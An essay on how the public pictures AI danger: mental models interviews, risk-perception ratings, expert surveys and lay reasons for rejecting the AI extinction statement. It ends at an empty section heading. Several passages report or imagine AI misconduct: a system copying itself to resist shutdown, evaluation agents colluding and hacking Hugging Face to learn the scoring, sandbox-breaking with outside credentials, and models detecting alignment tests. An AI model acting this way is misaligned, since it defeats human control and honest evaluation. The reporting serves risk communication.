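# How the public understands AI danger, and what that means for communicating catastrophic risk

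## Mental models and how researchers study beliefs about risk

People who have never studied artificial intelligence (AI) still have ideas about how it could hurt them. Psychologists call these ideas a mental model, meaning a person's beliefs about how something causes its effects. People use mental models to judge what could happen and what would prevent it. For example, someone who thinks cold air causes colds puts on a scarf, while someone who blames viruses washes their hands. Both may worry equally about colds, so a poll that measured only worry would not show this difference.

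Many of the remedies for AI risk are public policies. Governments can require independent testing of AI systems, incident reports or a working shutdown mechanism, and they can limit development outright. Which of these policies voters find sensible depends partly on what they think could go wrong.

Public debate about AI covers two broad kinds of danger, present harms and catastrophic risk. Present harms are those that AI already causes, or that many reports say it causes, such as fraud, bias, lost jobs and harm to children. For example, a swindler might clone a young man's voice and call his grandmother for bail money. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. It can come from misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm. A terrorist group, for instance, might use an AI system to design a new virus. It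 can also come from loss of control, where AI systems act in ways that people did not intend and cannot stop. A system that keeps a company's servers running might copy itself to outside machines whenever engineers tried to switch it off, and spread through banks and power grids faster than anyone could remove it. The terms partly overlap, since voice-cloning fraud is also misuse, though on a small scale.

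Researchers have not settled whether the public distinguishes present harms from catastrophic risk or treats them as one danger, or whether treating them as one helps or hurts support for safety measures. To answer these questions, they need to record people's beliefs about cause and effect as well as measure how worried people are.

### From expert diagram to tested message

M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman wrote the standard handbook on making such a record. The method grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University about three decades ago, and researchers have since applied it to dozens of problems, from vaccines to river floods. The handbook chapter *Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) starts from the assumption that a communicator must understand both the risk and what the audience already believes about it.

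A mental models study begins with an expert model, a diagram of the causes, effects and possible controls of a risk. Each factor is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that knowing the first should change a prediction about the second. For example, knowing a patient's age changes the predicted odds of severe COVID-19. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, 2023) advises consulting the audience before the scientists, because the diagram should cover what people need for the decisions they face.

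Once the diagram is largely complete, researchers begin the interviews. They try to get people talking as much as possible while introducing as few outside ideas and terms as possible. An interviewer might open with "Tell me about AI", follow up only on what the person has raised ("You mentioned jobs, can you say more?"), and wait until late in the interview to raise any topics from the diagram that have not come up. This order matters because a person who has never thought about machines escaping human control can easily agree that it is worrying once an interviewer has suggested it, and the transcript would then contain the interviewer's idea.

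The researchers then code the transcripts by assigning each statement to a node or arrow of the expert model, or marking it as something the model lacks. In interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, for example, people assumed that the gas contaminated a home for a long time, as toxic waste contaminates a dump, when a householder can readily fix the problem. Someone with that belief has little reason to test for radon, and a leaflet about how many people it kills would not change the belief.

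Experts sometimes have gaps in their knowledge too. In Kenya, researchers wanted to know why farmers rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. The experts had not realized that shoppers did not want dipped birds because of fears about the chemicals. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff treat such a discovery as a reason to enlarge the expert model and, if necessary, recruit a scientist who knows about the missing factor.

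Interviews reveal which beliefs exist, but the samples are usually too small to show how common each one is. So the researchers turn the beliefs into a structured questionnaire and give it to a much larger sample. They draft a message only after this confirmatory survey. The message should reinforce what people already have right, supply what is missing and address what is wrong. In the simplest test of the draft, members of the audience read it and say aloud whatever they think, which exposes passages that readers find unclear, misinterpret or dislike for their tone. The researchers then revise the draft and test it again.

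### A worked example

A small invented example shows how this would go for AI. Suppose that a team has drawn an expert model of loss of control with seven nodes:

1. Competition between developers
2. Capability of the AI system
3. Testing before release
4. Goals that the makers did not intend
5. Access to computers, money and infrastructure
6. People's ability to notice trouble and shut the system down
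7. Lasting loss of human control

Stronger competition increases capability and leaves less time for testing. Poor testing allows a system with unintended goals to enter use. Greater capability makes the system more useful, so its owners give it more access, and it also makes the system harder to catch or switch off. Unintended goals, wide access and failed shutdown together produce the final outcome. Safety measures act at particular nodes: a limit on development at node 2, a testing rule at node 3, and a shutdown requirement at node 6.

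Suppose an interviewee, asked what could go wrong with AI, answers, "They keep making it smarter, and one day it'll wake up and decide it hates us. It's already taking people's jobs, and look what those chatbots do to kids. I suppose if it got really bad they'd just pull the plug."

| What the person said | Node | Comparison with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| "keep making it smarter" | Capability | Match |
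| "wake up and decide it hates us" | Unintended goals | Right place, different cause: the diagram requires neither consciousness nor hatred |
| "taking people's jobs", "what those chatbots do to kids" | None | Outside the diagram, with no stated link to it |
| "they'd just pull the plug" | Shutdown | A certainty for the speaker, something that can fail in the diagram |
| Nothing | Competition, testing, access | Missing |

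A person whose mental model leaves out testing may not see what a law about testing is for and may regard it as red tape. If they believe the machine can always be unplugged, preparation looks unnecessary. If they also believe the machine must become conscious before it can be dangerous, evidence that chatbots feel nothing could reassure them completely, even though it would change none of the causal links in the diagram.

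"Already" is harder to code. The speaker may think that job losses are the first stage of the machines taking over, or may be listing another bad thing about AI. A coder who guesses will produce a finding with no evidence behind it, so the interviewer has to ask how the job losses relate to the AI waking up. The reply might even improve the diagram. If the person explained that companies that have replaced their staff with AI now depend on it too much to turn it off, the team would have good reason to add a node for dependence, with an arrow to shutdown.

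For the confirmatory survey, the team could ask two thousand people whether an AI system would have to become conscious before it could act against its makers' wishes. If many said yes, a draft message might explain that a system without feelings can do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal. A test reader might respond, "So they're admitting they can't control it", and the team would then revise the draft.

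### Ratings of dread and unfamiliarity

Another research tradition, the psychometric paradigm, asks people to rate risks numerically rather than give causal explanations. Its leading figure is Paul Slovic, who argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-meant safety policies may fail if policymakers do not understand how the public thinks about hazards. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes the founding study, from 1978, in which Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues had people rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. These included whether the risk is voluntary, controllable, new and understood by science, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread.

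Answers to some of these questions rise and fall together. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such groupings, has repeatedly identified factors for dread, unfamiliarity (called "unknown risk" in the literature) and the number of people exposed. People see hazards high on dread as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and hazards high on unfamiliarity as new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. In the early studies, raters put nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale for every characteristic, but they saw X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more familiar and much less dreadful.

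The largest recent collection of ratings, reported in Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, complicates this map. It covered 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. About 1,500 people rated how risky each one was, and a separate group of 2,360 rated the nine characteristics. Two underlying dimensions accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in the characteristics, but the first accounted for most of that, and the questions about newness and familiarity were at least as closely related to the first as to the second. The nine characteristics together predicted about 82 percent of the variation in riskiness from one hazard to another. Adding data on the words that people freely associate with each hazard raised the figure to 91 percent, so the standard questions leave out something that people have in mind. Data collection ended in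 October 2022, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT, so the ratings of AI may be out of date.

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, who rated seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7. Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, scored highest on unfamiliarity at 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media at 3.56. Its dread score of 4.39 was barely above the average for the seven hazards. Its overall riskiness score was 3.94, far below malware at 6.27 and higher only than ordinary internet browsing. Workers who dreaded AI more also tended to rate it as riskier, but how unfamiliar they found it was barely related to how risky they thought it was.

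In these results, AI is the strangest item on a short list of online nuisances. The results offer little evidence about how people view catastrophe, because the researchers defined generative AI for participants as a tool for making original content, with ChatGPT as an example, and the list didn't include nuclear power or a pandemic for comparison. The participants were all Italian-speaking workers, and one of the study's authors works for the company that funded it.

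Ratings research also produced the idea of the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing by their overall feeling about it. Something they feel bad about seems both riskier and less useful. The evidence is that the more useful people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it, a pattern that *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes as consistent across fields such as gene technology and nuclear energy. The pattern alone does not prove that feeling is the cause, because a person could have good grounds for thinking something dangerous and rate it less useful for that reason. But if the heuristic operates, a news story about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager could raise someone's estimate of the risk of human extinction even if they see no connection between the two.

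Many people don't fit this pattern, especially specialists. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Among the public, the share was 21 percent.

Ratings and interviews have roughly complementary strengths. Ratings are cheap to collect, allow comparison between hazards and work even when people know little, which is why *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) favors them for technologies that are still young. But two people can give AI the same rating for uncontrollability when one thinks politicians will not stand up to technology companies and the other thinks a clever enough machine would resist its operators. An interview would quickly reveal the difference. Interviews are slow, though, and their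 results depend on the coder's judgment. They also depend on the expert model, which is a serious problem when the subject is AI.

### Specialists disagree about the yardstick

The researchers in the radon study could safely call the public's belief a mistake because experts agree that householders can get rid of radon. AI specialists disagree about the causal links themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion: that AI is a controllable tool, and that future AI is an agent that people may be unable to control.

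The experts are split on claims in the seven-node diagram. Of Field's respondents, 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, 37 percent that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 51 percent that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. About a third of these experts therefore agree with the invented interviewee who believed AI could simply be unplugged. That remark would count as correct or as a gap in knowledge depending on which camp drew up the expert model.

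Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains much of the disagreement. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. The causation could equally run the other way, since people who find an argument implausible rarely study it. The sample is also small. Only one in ten of those contacted replied, and the roughly ten safety researchers came mostly from the fellowship program Field belonged to.

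Larger surveys do not resolve the matter because their questions differ. In 2023 the group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Field, roughly 40 percent of respondents in the group's polling put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above one in ten. In June and July 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, surveyed 4,260 researchers and included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11 percent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 10 percent, misinformation at 9 percent and jobs at 7 percent.

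The same researcher could give both answers, putting the chance of extinction at 15 percent but naming job losses as the top worry because they look certain. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters with privileged access to the truth and hides how unsure and varied their views are. The objection is fair, and even people who never think about the subject will give a number if a survey requires one. But the question O'Donovan and colleagues asked has the opposite bias, because it doesn't record any danger that a respondent ranks second.

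The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam, the main coder, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The team counted alignment and control (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent) separately from existential risk. Adding them all to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, and probably less, because one answer could have up to three codes. The team could also code an answer about terrorists building weapons with AI as malicious use, however many deaths the respondent had in mind. The survey is good evidence that few AI researchers in 2024 had extinction uppermost in their minds. It is weaker evidence for the team's further conclusion that researchers tend to see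 AI as "normal technology", because 51 percent of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the questionnaire left undefined, is inevitable.

A third picture comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their judgments in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results from a panel of 272 experts, whom the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes as specialists in AI risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as usual. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, the panel gave all 24 more than a 5 percent chance.

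Those figures are less startling given how broadly the study defined a catastrophe. It could mean more than a million deaths, but also the collapse of democratic norms or more than $100 billion in damage, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Any of the 18 risks could therefore count as catastrophic without threatening extinction. False information ranked in the top five for expected severity, along with weapons and cyberattacks. The panel also answered in late 2025, more than a year after the London survey, so some of the difference may reflect advances in AI between the two.

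The numbers rest on assumptions that often go unstated. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the assumptions behind arguments for existential risk, including controllability.

The interview method can still be useful for AI, but disagreement among experts changes what counts as an error. A careful team would mark the arrows on its diagram that experts dispute, and record a lay belief about one of them as taking a side. It would count a belief as a mistake only if neither camp of experts holds it, such as the belief that banning cloned voices would stop an AI system from copying itself to new machines. The two camps have more in common than the clusters suggest. In Field's survey, 77 percent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed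 with both.

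## What people think could go wrong with AI

Searches found no study that applies the full mental models method (an expert diagram, interviews, then a confirmatory survey) to catastrophic AI risk. Researchers have applied similar methods to narrower questions. Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, studied how the public and developers in Singapore think about AI in self-driving cars. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports 21 interviews about how people think services such as ChatGPT work, with an interest in privacy. Anyone who wants to know what people believe about catastrophe has to piece it together from general conversations about AI and short written answers.

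*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) is the closest match in design. It was produced by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on explaining social problems. The researchers interviewed 11 researchers and advocates to establish what the public ought to know, then compared their account with two-hour interviews with 25 Americans. The experts specialized in predictive algorithms, which police forces, child welfare offices and hospitals use to forecast crime, abuse or illness, and they talked mostly about bias. The study can stand in for the open-ended half of a mental models study because it records how people reason about AI when the questions start out broad. However, it can't show where lay people differ from experts on loss of control, because the expert account didn't cover it.

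### What comes up in open conversation

Conklin and colleagues found that most of these interviewees thought of AI as impressive new gadgets, and that Alexa and Fitbit came to mind more readily than robots taking over. People talked about data being "fed" into AI, which then "spits out" an answer, and had little idea what happens in between. Many thought of prediction as a kind of clairvoyance and welcomed it. Hardly anyone worried about a surveillance state, and one person suggested implanting chips in at-risk children so that social workers could watch them around the clock.

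When interviewees did talk about a takeover, they reasoned that AI always improves, so it will eventually surpass people and then be in charge. This reasoning goes straight from capability to the final outcome in the seven-node diagram of loss of control, skipping testing, goals, access and shutdown. Someone who reasons this way can see why a government might stop AI from getting smarter, but has no particular reason to want better tests.

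The FrameWorks Institute normally reports a way of thinking only if it appears in a large majority of interviews, so these ideas were common among the people interviewed. But the interviews took place in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

A later study, *Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024), came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. It drew on interviews with 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts. The questions, none of which mentioned catastrophe, began with what interviewees think of when they hear "artificial intelligence" and went on to what AI does badly, whether they trust it, what it will be able to do in future and whether anything about it worries them.

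Experts and members of the public both kept returning to two subjects, humanness and ethics. Humanness means the traits that people think set humans apart from other intelligent things. Interviewees discussed ethics by treating AI as something that people make and use. The two groups expressed similar views in slightly different words, so experts as well as the public compare AI with a person. However, the sample may make the groups look more alike than they are, because 20 of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree and none was over 60.

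People may also describe AI in human terms because they have no better words. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that interviewees in the United States and India lacked a vocabulary for how chatbots work, so they used words like "thinking" and "reading". A researcher who took those words literally when coding the interviews could conclude that people hold beliefs they don't.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how people form folk theories, or informal explanations, of chatbots. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from trying chatbots out, and compared them to familiar objects. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what it is like and what to expect of it, and shaped how they used it. Such theories could plausibly affect beliefs about danger too. For example,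 someone who takes "learning" to mean what a child does may expect the machine to grow up and want independence.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of such comparisons. It gathered 11,790 usable answers from Americans who were asked, between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and say why. The most common comparisons were to tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives (10 percent) and to brains (10 percent), followed by search engines (9 percent), assistants (8 percent) and robots (8 percent). Only half a percent compared AI to a thief. The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 percent over that period, as teachers and friends became more common and computers and search engines less common.

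Few of the metaphors were menacing, though one person compared AI to a tame wolf. This is weak evidence that people feel safe, because they were asked how AI works. Someone who calls AI a calculator may still expect it to take their job. The researchers also report that the metaphors became 41 percent warmer, but they scored warmth with software that rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm.

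People give a different list when asked directly what they fear. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to write down their fears and hopes about AI. Respondents mentioned lost jobs most often, 144 times. They mentioned irresponsible use by criminals, companies and governments 66 times and misinformation 55 times. Some feared that AI would become uncontrollable or conscious, but loss of control was not among the five most common themes.

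The paper's summary nevertheless says that the public fears AI getting out of control. Participants also chose between pairs of fears and hopes that the researchers had taken from prominent people in AI. An idea can do well in such a vote even if few people would have raised it themselves.

People tend to notice the AI failures that appear on the screen. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists checked which kind each one illustrated. In one, Waso advises the owner of a dog with diarrhea to put the dog down and lists nearby clinics. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developer, such as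 collecting data improperly.

The researchers built the scenarios around incidents that the press and others had reported, so the survey did not cover catastrophe. The blind spot still matters for catastrophic risk, because many of the decisions that could lead to loss of control, such as how to train a system and how long to test it, also happen where users can't see them.

### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

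In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most direct evidence on why people reject that idea is *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities. The organization recruited 1,101 Americans online that year and asked them whether they agreed with the statement and why. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

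| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
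| AI is not capable of it | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

Few respondents gave the reasons in the lower rows, about 30 for "Humans will stay in control" and about 17 for "not capable." The coders counted only what people wrote explicitly. They also did not code the explanations of those who agreed with the statement, some of whom may have feared extinction because they expected AI to become conscious. So the table lists the objections that came to mind and doesn't measure how many Americans hold each belief. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may make up reasons afterward for a view they hold on other grounds.

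Many of the people who named other priorities were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war and could still have supported rules on AI. People often named climate change as a competing priority. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3 percent mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. The researchers found this difference in an exploratory analysis and recommend checking it in a larger sample.

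These answers are more than three years old, and AI has changed a good deal since, which matters most for the "not yet" answers. One respondent said Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, and another said AI was just rewriting information. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a length of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's mostly software tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

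None of that means today's systems could cause extinction, so "not yet" is still literally true. But many respondents went from "not yet" to "no need to worry now", which assumes there will be time to act once the danger is clear. METR estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, AI systems could handle tasks about a hundred times longer by the end of the two years it might take to pass a law.

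The evidence against the belief in human control is stronger. One respondent argued that companies could clearly control exactly what AI does, because they had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. But in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The agents carried out the attack without bodies or proof of consciousness, which also counts against the "not capable" and "no body" objections.

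Developers can make such behavior rarer. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39 percent of test scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

No incident of this kind can settle whether AI will cause extinction or whether climate change deserves more attention. Many AI researchers would also call extinction unlikely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A member of the public who thinks extinction improbable may therefore agree with the typical researcher about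 the odds, and disagree only with people who consider a 5 percent chance of such an outcome an emergency.

### "It will only do as programed"

These objections rest on a few beliefs about cause and effect that also recur in the interviews. One is that AI is a program and can do only what someone has told it to. This belief fits the picture of data going in and answers coming out, and much of it is correct, since people choose the data, design the training and decide where to use the finished system. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which draws on tests with more than 8,000 Americans between 2022 and 2024, advises campaigners to stress this human involvement because many people assume that AI runs entirely by itself.

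The word "programed" is misleading because developers write the code that trains a modern AI system, but nobody writes its behavior line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside the system until its answers improve, and developers discover much of what it will do by trying it out. Specialists accept this description, but Field's survey showed that they disagree about whether advanced systems will develop goals of their own.

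If AI does only what its programmers tell it to do, the sensible measures are accurate data, competent staff and a way to sue when something goes wrong. Testing before release then seems like a check for mistakes, which a company can do itself. Laws that make developers search for behavior nobody asked for would seem pointless.

### Harm needs feelings, consciousness or a body

People who fear an AI takeover and people who dismiss the idea often both believe that AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous. When the FrameWorks Institute asked 250 Americans to define AI, one of the four themes in their answers was that AI is a sentient, autonomous entity. In the institute's focus groups and interviews, participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured when they read that it is not conscious. Rethink Priorities' respondents made the same assumption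 when they wrote that a machine without emotions has no reason to take over.

Hatred and ambition, as people know them, probably require a mind that feels, but the diagram of loss of control includes neither. A chess program feels nothing about the game, yet it will sacrifice its queen to win. Specialists disagree about whether a far more capable system is likely to pursue a badly chosen goal as single-mindedly. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that the debate was fragmented and that its bold claims often lacked support.

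It makes sense to care about what AI can reach, because software with no connection to the outside world could do little damage. But AI can reach a lot without a body. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through the accounts that users connect to them, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). AI can also get people to do things. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

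Someone who thinks AI must be conscious or have a body to be dangerous might support a ban on sentient machines or armed robots. The same person would see limits on an AI office assistant's access to bank accounts and servers as unnecessary, because they would consider it a harmless tool.

The belief that AI can't be a threat without consciousness also divides the people who want to educate the public. The FrameWorks Institute's message that AI isn't aware like humans reassured people, which the institute counts as a success because it wants them to stop worrying about robot overlords and think about biased data. Rethink Priorities lists the same belief among the objections that AI safety advocates often answer, and suggests spreading those answers more widely. FrameWorks' message may be true, but it is a poor reason to feel calm about a takeover.

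### "Just pull the plug"

One of Rethink Priorities' respondents admitted they didn't fully understand AI and asked why someone couldn't just shut off the computer running it. A minority of the experts in Field's study are also confident that AI could be shut off. Every AI system does run on machines that need electricity, and companies routinely withdraw models and shut down servers.

Shutting down an AI works if somebody notices the problem in time, knows which machines to turn off, has the authority to do it and can accept the disruption. Each of these conditions can fail. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and after that they can't switch off every copy. A hospital that runs its wards with AI might hesitate to switch it off even if something looked wrong.

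Problems with AI systems are also getting harder to notice. In a British government test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a system behaves as intended (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). A system that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good results are less reassuring. Specialists disagree most about whether an AI system would ever act to prevent its own shutdown outside a test.

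People who believe a dangerous AI could simply be unplugged will probably accept a law that requires an off switch, since it sounds cheap and obvious. They will see less need for rules that keep the switch usable, such as monitoring, emergency drills and limits on what AI may control. Slowing development would seem needlessly expensive to them, because they think someone could just turn the AI off.

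### The danger is people using it

In the 2020 FrameWorks interviews, people tended to see technology as objective and well meant, and they blamed individual "bad actors" when it did harm. NIST's interviewees likewise thought of AI as something that people make and use. Plenty of evidence supports this view. People use voice cloning to commit fraud, for example, and malicious use was the most common worry among the AI researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed.

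People differ over who the bad actors are, and this affects which safety measures they find sensible. Someone thinking of scammers will want police and prison sentences. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents was more afraid of governments using AI on their own citizens, which calls for limits on the state. NUS's *Understanding user interactions and perceptions of AI risk in Singapore* (2023) describes five focus groups with 36 people, in which users wondered whether technology companies had programmed AI to manipulate them. People who suspect this have reason to support inspecting the companies. Many of the 960 Americans surveyed by Li and colleagues wanted action not only from government and industry but also from users and the public.

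Specialists who reject the bad-actor view have different reasons. Those whom FrameWorks interviewed object that a police force can do harm with a biased algorithm even if every officer means well. Those who worry about loss of control object that a system can do damage that nobody wanted. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI was running an evaluation, and no criminal was directing the system. It is still possible to blame people for the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A person who counts careless developers among the bad actors can find testing and incident reporting sensible, while someone who thinks only of criminals will see both as a burden on the innocent.

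Some people doubt that anything can be done about the risks of AI. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people and asked them to imagine a massive cyberattack that disrupted daily life. Participants worried about jobs and privacy but often felt powerless, and they saw the rise of AI as inevitable. The need for regulation was still a theme of the interviews.

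## Where beliefs about AI danger come from

People form beliefs such as "an AI would have to become conscious before it could be dangerous" or "someone could always unplug it" from things they already know, and few people are taught them. When people meet something unfamiliar, they group it with something familiar, form a concrete image of it, and then revise that image through use, news and conversation.

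Suppose a bus driver hears that her bank now uses AI to decide on loans. She assumes it is like the bank's other computers and expects it to be fast, impersonal and bad at handling exceptions. Then she sees a television report on AI illustrated with a metal skull from a film. A month later she asks a chatbot to help with a letter of complaint, and it is polite but gets a date wrong. Her brother tells her about a lawsuit over a chatbot and a teenager. By now her picture of AI includes a bank computer, a killer robot and a careless assistant, and which one she mentions to a pollster may depend on the question.

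The evidence on how people form beliefs about AI danger is uneven. Researchers have run experiments on what people associate with robots, the wording of articles about AI, descriptions of what an AI can do, and written warnings. Claims about the influence of films and chatbot use rest mostly on people's own accounts.

### Anchoring and objectification

Classing and picturing come from the theory of social representations, which the psychologist Serge Moscovici developed in a 1961 study of how people in France understood psychoanalysis. According to Sammut and Howarth's *Social Representations* (2014), the main purpose of these representations, which are ideas people share, is to make unfamiliar things familiar. Anchoring, or classing, places something unfamiliar in a familiar category, as when someone who has never read Freud decides that psychoanalysis is a kind of confession. Objectification,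 or picturing, gives the idea an image or a statement that people can treat as part of the world, such as the psychoanalyst's couch.

When people put AI in a category, they tend to assume its problems have the causes and remedies typical of that category. Someone who thinks of AI as an appliance will expect a fault to lead to a repair or recall, while someone who thinks of it as a weapon may look for treaties and inspectors.

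According to the theory, people can also hold incompatible ideas and use them on different occasions, which its supporters call cognitive polyphasia. An interviewee who says that AI only follows its program, and later says that it will take over, may be doing this. A researcher who codes only one of these remarks would record only part of what the person thinks.

In *God Like Robots*, Spatola and Urbanska tested what people associate with AI without asking them directly. They showed participants a word, hid it so quickly that people hardly noticed it, and then asked whether a string of letters was a real word. Participants recognized religious words faster than neutral ones after being shown words for gods, and also after words for artificial entities such as robots. The researchers conclude that people make sense of AI partly by comparing it to gods. The experiment is good evidence of an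 association, but it can't show how the association formed or whether it makes anyone more afraid.

The evidence for objectification comes from word associations. In *A structural approach of the AI social representations*, Gerakopoulou and Christakis (2025) asked 249 Greek students of media and communication for the first three to five words that "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. The answers fell into six groups: technology, future, threats, uses, robots and human characteristics, with technology and the future at the core. The researchers argue that the robot gives familiar human traits to a technology whose uses and threats the students saw only vaguely.

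Such images correlate with people's attitudes toward robots. Brondi, Pivetti and colleagues (2021), in *What do we expect from robots?*, collected associations with the word "robot" from 422 young Italians. Those who saw robots as concrete objects in everyday life tended to like them and to accept them in more roles, including care and education, while those with more distant images were more negative. The survey can't show which came first, since disliking robots may also lead people to picture them as distant.

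News coverage supplies some of the public's images of AI danger. Gerakopoulou and Christakis describe an analysis by Crépel and Cardon of about 30,000 English-language articles on AI from 2015 to 2019, of which 7.1 percent were critical. The criticism was of two kinds. One was about robots with wills of their own threatening humanity's survival in the distant future. The other was about algorithms that discriminate, spy on people and spread harmful content, with particular social groups as the victims and laws as the remedy. A regular reader could come to think of catastrophe and present harms as separate things, even though the same AI system might be capable of both.

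The theory's weakness is its flexibility. Researchers have used anchoring and objectification to study subjects as different as madness and news coverage of climate change (the latter in Höijer's *Social Representations Theory*, 2011). Almost any comparison can count as an anchor, so the theory is better at describing a picture of AI after the fact than at predicting which one people will adopt. Critics have also questioned how far people share these representations.

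### Film plots people can imagine but do not expect

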